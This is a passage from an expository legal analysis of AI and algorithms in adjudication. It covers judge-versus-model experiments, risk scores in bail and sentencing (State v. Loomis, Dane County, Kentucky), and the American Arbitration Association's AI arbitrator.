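A general warning about AI could well do the same, because it doesn't help jurors distinguish one program from another. It would apply equally to DNA software analyzing a clean two-person sample, where errors are very rare, and to a crash-analysis program that is wrong 40 percent of the time on wet roads. An error rate for conditions like those in the case would give jurors a reason to treat the two differently, but the New Jersey study did not test giving them one. The rate would probably have to come from a witness, because a judge who gives it comes close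 to commenting on the evidence.

People find it harder to follow instructions to ignore something altogether. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to assume that jurors could hear one defendant's confession and disregard it when judging the co-defendant it named. Judges have similar trouble. Wistrich and Rachlinski, in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, use inadmissible evidence to illustrate how hard it is for judges to set aside an intuition, even one based on information they have ruled inadmissible. In a trial without a jury, a judge who excludes a chatbot's "0 percent at fault" conclusion has already read it and may still be influenced by it.

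### A war crimes appeal, for judges, students and a language model

Since researchers can rarely recruit judges, some have begun to use language models as participants. The same experiments also test the models as decision-makers.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) began the best-known comparison of judges and law students. The researchers gave 31 US federal judges an appeal, adapted from a real case, by a general convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that said no, which supported the conviction, and the other half received one that said yes. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked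 the tribunal. His later conduct had no bearing on the legal question. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), the same researchers gave the materials to 91 law students.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the percentage of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

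| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88 | 61 | 72 |

The table best supports the claim that the students followed the law. It gives less support to the rest of the usual summary, which is that the model also followed the law while the judges followed their sympathies. Almost all of the judges' leaning comes from the first two rows. In the other two, the kind of defendant made a difference of only five points. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each of their percentages is based on about eight people. The judges were also twice as likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction when precedent favored reversing it as when precedent favored upholding it, which neither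 sympathy nor law explains.

GPT-4o upheld about three in four convictions even when precedent favored reversal, so it followed precedent less closely than the label "formalist" suggests. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward affirming because most appeals fail. Upholding these convictions was not an error, since the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, but the precedent influenced the students more than it did the model.

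The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, so an appeals court reading them would have found nothing to correct, unlike the court that read Judge Lang's remarks about the Pelkey video.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more like the judges, with little success. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, the defendant's character still didn't affect its decisions, and precedent no longer did either. When they asked it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its decisions. They present this as a step toward human behavior, but by their own description the model was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, while the judges leaned the other way.

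Posner and Saran then repeated the test with other models and settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were both runs of GPT-4.1, where precedent shifted the model's decisions in the wrong direction at one randomness setting and in the right direction at another. Several newer models showed some response to sympathy. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because the full trial record was too long for it and it worked from summaries. That seems unlikely, since the details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which it received in full.

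### A car accident and a cap on damages

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a dispute closer to their daily work than a war crimes appeal. A woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

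In some versions the case was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends had lived. They also made either the woman or the driver more likable.

They had registered their plan in advance and reported no evidence that sympathy mattered. That is a useful check on the war crimes result, but sixty-one judges were too few to rule out a large effect. In the figures that Posner and Saran reproduce, judges applied the cap 21 percentage points more often when the driver was the sympathetic one, with a margin of error running from 9 points in the opposite direction to 52 points in the same direction. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reported a much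 bigger series of experiments, which found that judges' feelings about litigants influenced their rulings. For example, judges were more willing to call pasting a false visa into a passport forgery when the man who did it was a hired killer than when he was a father trying to earn money for his critically ill daughter's treatment.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the accident case to OpenAI's GPT-5, which chose the answer the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs. The judges had chosen it 52 percent of the time, no better than chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it applied the law of the friends' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

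The judges' 52 percent also combines different results under the two legal standards. Averaged over the versions, they matched the expected answer about 77 percent of the time under Wyoming's clear rule and about 45 percent under South Dakota's looser standard. They were most reluctant when the South Dakota standard pointed to the cap, which only 18 percent applied when the injured woman was sympathetic and 33 percent when the driver was. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who had read a graphic account of her injuries wanted her fully compensated, and that the standard left them room to do it.

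The answer key may be unreliable. South Dakota's test lists several connections to weigh, including the place of the injury, so a judge who chose Nebraska because the accident happened there may have used the discretion the law gives. Posner and Saran acknowledge this and say the gap between judges and models may be smaller than it looks. GPT-5 scored perfectly, finding the conventional answer and ignoring irrelevant details about the parties every time. The experiment could not test whether it would notice a case in which the conventional answer is wrong, because no version contained one.

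In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner drew a more skeptical conclusion from the students: "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is weaker than it sounds. Students would make poor judges because they lack experience in running trials, weighing witnesses and foreseeing a ruling's effects, but that inexperience doesn't make them wrong to ignore whether a defendant later worked for reconciliation. Posner's argument is stronger on the damages cap, where the judges' departures may have served justice and a model that never departs would not.

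*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. Accuracy was harder to establish than consistency because the researchers had to use the judges' average as the benchmark, which assumes that judges who disagree with one another are right on average.

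### Changing the order changes the winner

The order of the arguments can sway models considerably, though irrelevant personal details had little effect on the strongest models in these tests. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which language models argued the two sides of a legal question and other models decided who won. When the researchers presented the same arguments with the parties in the opposite order, the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. A judge who tossed a coin each time would change the winner in 50 percent, so at the upper end the order mattered more than the arguments.

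Some of the models consistently favored a position, such as the party presented first, while others were unstable. To check that this was not ordinary randomness, the researchers asked the models to decide the same questions without any arguments, and the answers were much more consistent. So the instability appeared when the models were given arguments, as they would be if a court or arbitrator used them. 3M's expert had asked ChatGPT for a particular result. Nobody asked these models for one, but a change that no lawyer would regard as relevant was still enough to reverse the outcome.

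*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) put language models on simulated juries in controversial criminal cases. The models tended to stick to their early impressions, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or hurt his case. Psychologists report both patterns in people. The paper suggests that lawyers could rehearse trials on such juries.

Lawyers should be careful about using language models to predict how jurors will react. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with real people in mock trials involving redacted confessions, where a court has removed a co-defendant's name. The models repeatedly interpreted the evidence differently from the people, and their errors were not random, so averaging many simulated jurors would not remove them. University of Turku's *AI models show promise in evaluating complex forensic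 evidence in legal contexts* (2025) reports a repeat of Garrett's firearms experiment with language models, in which models supplied with forensic knowledge assessed the testimony critically. This result is encouraging for tools that help lawyers find weaknesses in an expert's report, but it is a poor guide to what jurors will do, since Garrett's jurors mostly treated the cautious and the confident examiner alike.

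Anyone who uses a model to decide or predict a case can easily test for order effects by running it with the parties in both orders and discarding any verdict that changes. Courts cannot do this with a jury, which hears the case only once. In American trials, the party with the burden of proof usually speaks first and last.

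## Risk scores shown to judges before they decide

A risk score is a number or label that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. In many American courts, judges see one before they set bail or pass sentence. The ordinary rules of evidence generally do not govern those decisions, so a score can reach the judge without satisfying Rule 702, and proposed Rule 707 would not change that. Courts have used scores in hundreds of thousands of cases, so researchers can study how judges respond to a machine's advice outside the laboratory.

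### From a rate to a recommendation

Developers build risk scores by finding which facts in past defendants' records were associated with later arrests or missed court dates. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used bail tool, adds up whole-number weights for nine factors covering age, current charge and criminal record. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

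Such a score describes a group. Suppose police made a new arrest of 40 out of every 100 people released with a record like the defendant's. That rate is an inference, and it can be accurate although nobody knows whether this defendant belongs with the 40 or the 60. "Detain him" also requires a judgment about which mistake is worse. If jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble is *k* times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime, and jail would prevent that crime, detention makes sense only when the probability of a new crime, *p*, satisfies

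*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, so the judge should release him. If the missed crime is three times as bad, *k* is one-third and the threshold drops to 25 percent, so the judge should detain him. A 40 percent risk can therefore support either decision, and data on past defendants cannot determine *k*. Many tools still recommend an action, so a judge who reads "cash bail recommended" receives something close to a conclusion, based on a value of *k* that someone else chose.

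### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe. COMPAS rated his risk as high on three scales, each from one to ten.

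The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the trial judge, who told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" all suggested an extremely high risk. The judge sentenced him to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

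Loomis argued on appeal that the score denied him due process, partly because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the information behind the score, since the report listed 21 questions with his answers. FindLaw's copy of the opinion reproduces three of them: 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But a defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests still cannot tell whether the program gives them a sensible weight. In the DNA cases, tests on samples of known composition partly compensated for the hidden source code. Nobody had yet tested COMPAS on offenders in Wisconsin, and studies elsewhere had reached different conclusions. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 California study found it reliable,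 although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard.

COMPAS's secret method may have added little predictive accuracy. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. She also complained that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and that her colleagues had nevertheless refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

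Loomis's second objection was that using COMPAS meant sentencing him for what other people had done. His expert compared COMPAS to the tables insurers use to sort drivers into groups. The state's own guidance acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offense. The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and relied on judges to weigh the rest of the case.

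That objection applies equally to a judge who predicts from experience, since the judge is also generalizing from other people. A more specific problem is double counting. The trial judge listed Loomis's history, his supervision record and the score as if they were separate reasons, and later said that the score had corroborated his findings. But COMPAS calculated the score largely from that same history. The score could still have added information by showing how often people with such a record reoffend, but a bar on a scale of one to ten does not give that rate.

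Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court allowed this because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that left out gender would give inaccurate scores for both.

### "Consider" but not "rely"

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence and set limits on how judges may use COMPAS scores in future cases. Judges may consider a score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, set the terms of supervision, or assess whether someone can live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

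Some of these limits are hard to separate from the permitted uses. For example, a judge who concludes that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison. In a concurrence, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits by saying that due process permits a judge to *consider* a score but not to *rely* on it. An appeals court cannot observe that difference because it lies in the judge's mind.

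Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors;
- scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
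- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The warning about race refers partly to a 2016 analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organization ProPublica. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed. A tool can produce that pattern even if people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in every group. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those labeled high risk and 30 percent of those labeled low risk reoffend. If the tool labels 60 people high risk in the first group and 30 in the second, it wrongly labels 24 of the 52 people who do not reoffend in the first group (46 percent), but only 12 of 61 in the second (20 percent). Whether that is unfair depends on why the first group has more high-risk labels, and unequal policing is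 one possible reason, but the warning does not explain any of this to the judge.

The court let Loomis's sentence stand because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had not mentioned the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Risk scores have remained in use. The Dane County Community Justice Council (2024) reported in *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* that several Wisconsin counties used the PSA, as did all of Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey.

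### The Dane County trial

Before adopting the PSA, Dane County, Wisconsin, let researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab decide at random which bail hearings would have the scores. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the lawyers and the court commissioner, the official who sets bail, saw the scores in half of the hearings. Nobody saw them in the other half, though the researchers could still calculate them. The commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment for release. The PSA report included a recommendation for one or the other, based on the scores and on local policies and resources.

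*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first arrests, a subset of the interim data. The counts in the table come from an earlier version of the paper (2024).

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all hearings | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
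| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The score moved decisions by 5.6 percentage points, nearly three times the standard error, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. It changed who had to post cash but hardly changed how many people did. Even when they saw the report, commissioners rejected almost half of its recommendations for cash bail but only about one in nine of its recommendations for a signature bond.

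Whether the changed decisions were better is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomization gets around this because, apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers can count the ones who receive a signature bond, and the rest receive cash bail needlessly. If one group has three fewer people per hundred hearings who receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble, it must have three more needless cash bails per hundred. The method therefore gives the change in errors but not the total.

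By this measure the score made no significant difference. Commissioners who saw it made about as many mistakes as those who did not, whether the mistake was needless cash bail or a release followed by a new crime.

The score recommended cash bail in 36 percent of hearings, while commissioners imposed it in 25 percent, and following the score mechanically would have produced more needless cash bail. But the trial never used the score alone to set bail, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its errors. The commissioners did clearly better overall only if a needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new crime. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the score did not do clearly better at any weight. The usual summary, that the judge beat the algorithm, therefore depends partly on the value chosen for this weight, *k*.

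Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it for a bail recommendation. It too recommended more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed. The test does not show how a current model with the full file would perform, because Llama 3 is now old and had only those inputs, while the commissioners also heard from the lawyers and saw the defendant.

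The full results appeared before this analysis of the interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found the same modest shift toward the tool's advice. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45 percent received a signature bond when commissioners saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. Most of the difference was an increase in cash bail of $500 or less. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), based on early data, had suggested that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated risky, but the 2025 analysis found no significant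 effect on errors for either sex.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the scores gave the commissioners little useful information. The researchers also estimate that the type of bail affected the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants, so even perfect predictions could have achieved little.

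The county did not wait for these results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a county manager, announced that the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report.

### Kentucky and Virginia: overrides, and who benefits from them

There is evidence of a much larger effect in Kentucky, where judges set bail by phone after a court officer described the case and read out a risk level. The officer's tool gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, but the judge heard only "low" (0 to 5), "moderate" (6 to 13) or "high." In June 2011 a new state law kept the tool but recommended release without payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

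Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. She also compared defendants just below the 14-point line with those just above it, subtracting the gap that existed before the law. In both comparisons, the recommendation increased release without payment by about 50 percent, or 10 to 15 percentage points across all low- and moderate-risk cases. Judges saw the same risk levels before and after the law, so they were responding to the advice and not to new information about the defendants.

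The legislature's cut-off of 14 points was a policy choice. About 90 percent of defendants scored below it, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent without payment. A cut-off matching their previous practice would have been 4 points. Even after the change, judges must have rejected the recommendation in about half the cases it covered.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime faces public anger, while hardly anyone notices a needless detention. If the judge followed the state's recommendation, the legislature shares the blame. To show the risk of departing from an assessment, she cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after prosecutors obtained low bail for a man who went on to kill six people. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.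 The Kentucky data fit this theory, but they also fit a simpler one. Judges may follow an instruction in a statute because it is the law, whether or not it is based on an algorithm. Dane County's recommendation had no such authority, which may be one reason it had less effect.

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with identical scores. Most of the gap came from differences between judges, because those who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. Two people with eight points could therefore receive different bail in different counties, even if each judge treated everyone in the courtroom alike. Megan Stevenson studied the same law in 2018 and found that its effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

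Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac then examined sentencing in Virginia, where a score identified people convicted of felonies who might avoid prison. Doleac (2019), presenting an early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, reported that scoring just above the "low-risk" cut-off raised the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. People just above and just below the cut-off had nearly the same scores, so the label must have caused most of that difference. In the published paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing reoffending. Albright cites them as finding that judges were more lenient toward white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. The scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

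Some of these overrides may have been justified. A judge may think a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old with the same risk, and sentencing law allows for that. But unless the judge gives a reason, an override made out of mercy looks the same in the data as one made out of bias.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that researchers know little about how judges' responses vary. Dane County's results fit that description better than Kentucky's, which is a reason to think Kentucky's statute was important in producing its result.

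### Does a warning keep the decision with the judge?

Defenders of risk scores say that a score is only advice and that, with proper warnings, the judge still decides. Two studies support the first point. Commissioners in Dane County rejected the tool's advice in about a quarter of hearings, and Kentucky judges did so far more often. But neither study compared scores with and without warnings, so they don't show that warnings work. Nobody appears to have tested Wisconsin's warnings in an experiment.

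In Loomis's own case, the sentencing report already warned that scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence anyway, and the judge cited the score when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin then treated the warning as evidence that the judge had known the scores' limits, which helped the sentence survive the appeal whether or not the warning had influenced him.

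Given Loomis's record, the judge may well be right that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But judges are poorly placed to know how they would have decided otherwise. In the war crimes experiment, judges seemed to respond to the defendant's character without mentioning it in their reasons. In Dane County, the score changed, on balance, about one decision in 18. Every commissioner could have sincerely believed that the score changed none of their decisions, and no single case file would have proved them wrong.

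The rule that courts may consider a score but may not treat it as determinative also fails in close cases, where any factor that counts at all can decide the outcome. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County bail hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the public defender asked for a signature bond. The official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and ordered the signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The defendant benefited, and the tool may have given good advice, but it decided the outcome.

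A more useful warning would state how well the score predicts outcomes locally. The cautions Wisconsin requires resemble the New Jersey instruction on eyewitnesses, which made jurors more skeptical without helping them tell strong evidence from weak. Telling a commissioner that a tool needs constant monitoring does not explain how much weight to give a 6. If the warning said that local defendants with a 6 missed court only slightly more often than those with a 2, the commissioner would know to give the score little weight. Such a warning requires outcome data, which Dane County collected and most places have not. Justice Abrahamson would have gone further than her colleagues and required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would give appeals courts something to review, although a busy judge could satisfy the requirement with the same paragraph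 every time.

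## The AI arbitrator and the rules of arbitration

A judge who receives a risk score still has to reach a decision and explain it. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, launched in November 2025, instead drafts the whole decision for a human arbitrator to review. The parties agree to this beforehand, and courts have little power to correct the result.

### Private judges and no Rule 702 hearing

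In arbitration, the parties to a dispute have a private judge decide it instead of a court. They usually agree to this in a contract, before any dispute arises. The arbitrator hears both sides and issues a decision, called an award, which courts enforce much like a judgment. An institution often supplies the procedural rules and a list of arbitrators. One of the best-known institutions is the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit founded in 1926.

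Arbitrators don't have to follow the rules of evidence that courts use. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2025), for example, the arbitrator decides what is relevant and may admit material that a court would exclude. Arbitrators don't hold Rule 702 hearings, which would achieve less than they do in court because an arbitrator who excluded a report would already have read it.

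Suppose the insurers of drivers A and B arbitrate the crash, and B's insurer submits the AI program's report that A would have stopped in time at 40 mph. No witness can explain how the program estimated the road's grip, and A's insurer objects. The arbitrator will probably admit the report and decide how much weight to give it. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that governs most US arbitration, a court may set aside an award because the arbitrator refused to hear "evidence pertinent and material to the controversy." The statute has no matching ground for an arbitrator who heard unreliable evidence, so excluding the report puts the award at more risk than admitting it. Most awards are confidential, so researchers can't collect them as they collected the nineteen federal opinions on Rule 901(b)(9).

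Arbitrators can find more guidance in the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London. According to Blakes' *Ciarb Issues Its First Guidelines for the Use of AI in Arbitration*, an arbitrator ruling on machine-generated content should consider the kind of tool, its possible bias, the quality of its data, and how the content connects to the record. The draft note to Rule 707 has roughly the same questions, but the guideline doesn't require arbitrators to exclude evidence that fails them. The law firm Baker McKenzie says arbitrators may also order experts and witnesses to disclose their use of AI. An arbitrator who does this at the first procedural meeting could avoid the argument over whether a chat log counts as a draft.

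A losing party has few ways to challenge an award. Under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may set it aside if:

1. a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means;
2. an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
3. an arbitrator refused to hear material evidence, refused a justified postponement, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights;
4. the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they produced no final and definite award.

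The list does not include errors of fact or law. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add such a ground by contract. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), it held that an arbitrator's reading of the parties' contract stands "however good, bad, or ugly." The Arizona appeals court could vacate Gabriel Horcasitas's sentence because the judge had given weight to an AI likeness, but a court reviewing an arbitration award would need one of the four grounds above to vacate it.

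### How the AI arbitrator produces an award

The service first covered two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator decides on documents alone, so no one has to judge the honesty of live witnesses. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the American Arbitration Association trained the program on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) adds that it refined the program with expert-labeled examples.

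Suppose a subcontractor claims $80,000 for extra excavation. The contractor replies that the contract required written approval for extra work and that it never gave any. The subcontractor relies on an email from the site manager: "Go ahead, we'll sort out the paperwork." Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its published description of the service, the case would proceed as follows:

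1. The subcontractor files its claim online and pays $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration, provided the contract calls for the association.
2. The subcontractor submits its arguments and evidence, the contractor answers, and the subcontractor may reply. Each has ten business days.
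3. The program summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries. It also prepares an account of the whole case with a timeline, on which the parties can comment. If the program has missed the email, the subcontractor can point it out here.
4. The program chooses a human arbitrator from the association's list. If a party objects to that person, for instance because of bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the program chooses another.
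5. The program identifies the key issues, such as whether the email counts as written approval, and the arbitrator may edit them. It then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. The program drafts an award with brief reasons and, if the subcontractor wins, a sum of money. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it. The award is due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback.

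The parties' check in step 3 guards against omissions. It could catch something like the missing stop sign in the one-sided crash report, because the party hurt by the omission reads the summary. The check also has a psychological purpose. In the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its then president, Bridget McCormack, cites research that people accept outcomes more readily when they feel understood.

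The parties check the program's account of the evidence, but that check doesn't cover the question that decides this case. They agree on what the email contains and dispute whether it satisfies the contract. They never see the program's analysis of that question or its draft award, so only the arbitrator checks its conclusion.

The American Arbitration Association tells users on its current page, *AI Arbitrator*, that "only the human arbitrator decides the case." But under its rules, the parties consent to have the program "make a preliminary decision in the case," which the arbitrator then reviews. Both statements can be true, since the arbitrator's signature makes the award binding. The rules better describe what the arbitrator receives, which is a complete answer to the ultimate issue, with reasons.

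Several design features reduce the risk of invented law and facts. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the draft cites the record, so a reviewer can look up each exhibit. The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* explains that the program is limited to defined collections of documents and retrieves relevant passages from them before it writes. The rules also forbid the program and the arbitrator to consider anything outside the parties' submissions.

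The training data are harder to assess. DNA software can be tested on mixtures whose contributors the laboratory knows, but past awards record only what arbitrators decided, and courts almost never checked whether those decisions were right. A model trained on them can learn how construction arbitrators reason, along with any habits they share. If arbitrators have tended to favor the side with better paperwork, the model will probably do so too. Developers could still measure whether the program agrees with a panel of experienced arbitrators on new files about as often as the arbitrators agree with one another.

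### The association's figures and outside assessments

On its current page, the association promises to resolve cases 20 to 25 percent faster and at 35 to 45 percent lower cost. It attributes similar figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator." But in October 2025, before the service opened, it had already published the same 20 to 25 percent and savings of "35% or greater," which it attributed to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the program had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The figures therefore began as estimates, and the page gives no number of completed cases to confirm them.

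Akin's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* gives another projection from the association, under which a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a saving of 40 to 50 percent. That is about twice the figure on the association's page. The projection is also ambitious given the deadlines. If the parties use all their time and nobody files a counterclaim, the response, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage. The parties can get an award in 45 days only by filing early.

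The cost figure is more plausible. A flat $2,500 is a small price for a binding decision on an $80,000 claim, and many contractors would otherwise write off a claim of $20,000. But the fee also limits the review. At $400 an hour, $2,500 covers a little over six hours of an arbitrator's time, and less after the association takes its share.

Outside lawyers have focused on the arbitrator who reviews the program's work. KJK's *AAA ICDR Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns that the arbitrator may rely too heavily on that work, and notes that courts have not yet tested whether such awards are enforceable. Quinn Emanuel suggests the process may be more transparent than ordinary arbitration, because the parties see how the program has understood their case, and human arbitrators rarely show them this. It also reports skepticism in the field about whether software can weigh evidence or judge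 credibility. Arbitrators who decide cases on documents alone don't assess live witnesses either, so that objection will matter more if the association extends the service to cases with hearings.

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it more than those who do not. This does not establish the title's suggestion that using AI builds trust, because the survey compares different people, and those who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it.

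The association has extended the service from construction disputes to commercial ones as well. In March 2026 it also launched the Resolution Simulator, which it says uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator to produce a simulated decision from one party's submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The simulator is meant to help a party decide whether to settle. In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association stresses that people should not confuse the two products, because a simulated decision is not binding.

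A contractor could run its submission through the simulator, reword it until the simulated decision improved, and then file that version with the AI arbitrator. Lawyers have always rehearsed their arguments, but they couldn't test them on a copy of the judge. If wording alone changes the simulated result, the contractor has learned how to win without improving its case. Researchers could also use the simulator in the public interest, by checking whether it gives the same answer when they reword or reorder identical evidence. In experiments on other models, swapping the order of the parties often changed the winner, and under the association's rules the claimant always submits first.

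### LaPaglia v. Valve

Parties who choose the AI arbitrator know that a program will draft their award, but John LaPaglia believed that a program had written his award without anyone's consent. The American Arbitration Association had appointed a human arbitrator, Saydah, to hear his antitrust and warranty claims against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Esports Legal News (2025) reports that the parties filed their last briefs on December 23, 2024. Saydah rejected every claim on January 7, 2025, the day he was due to leave on vacation.

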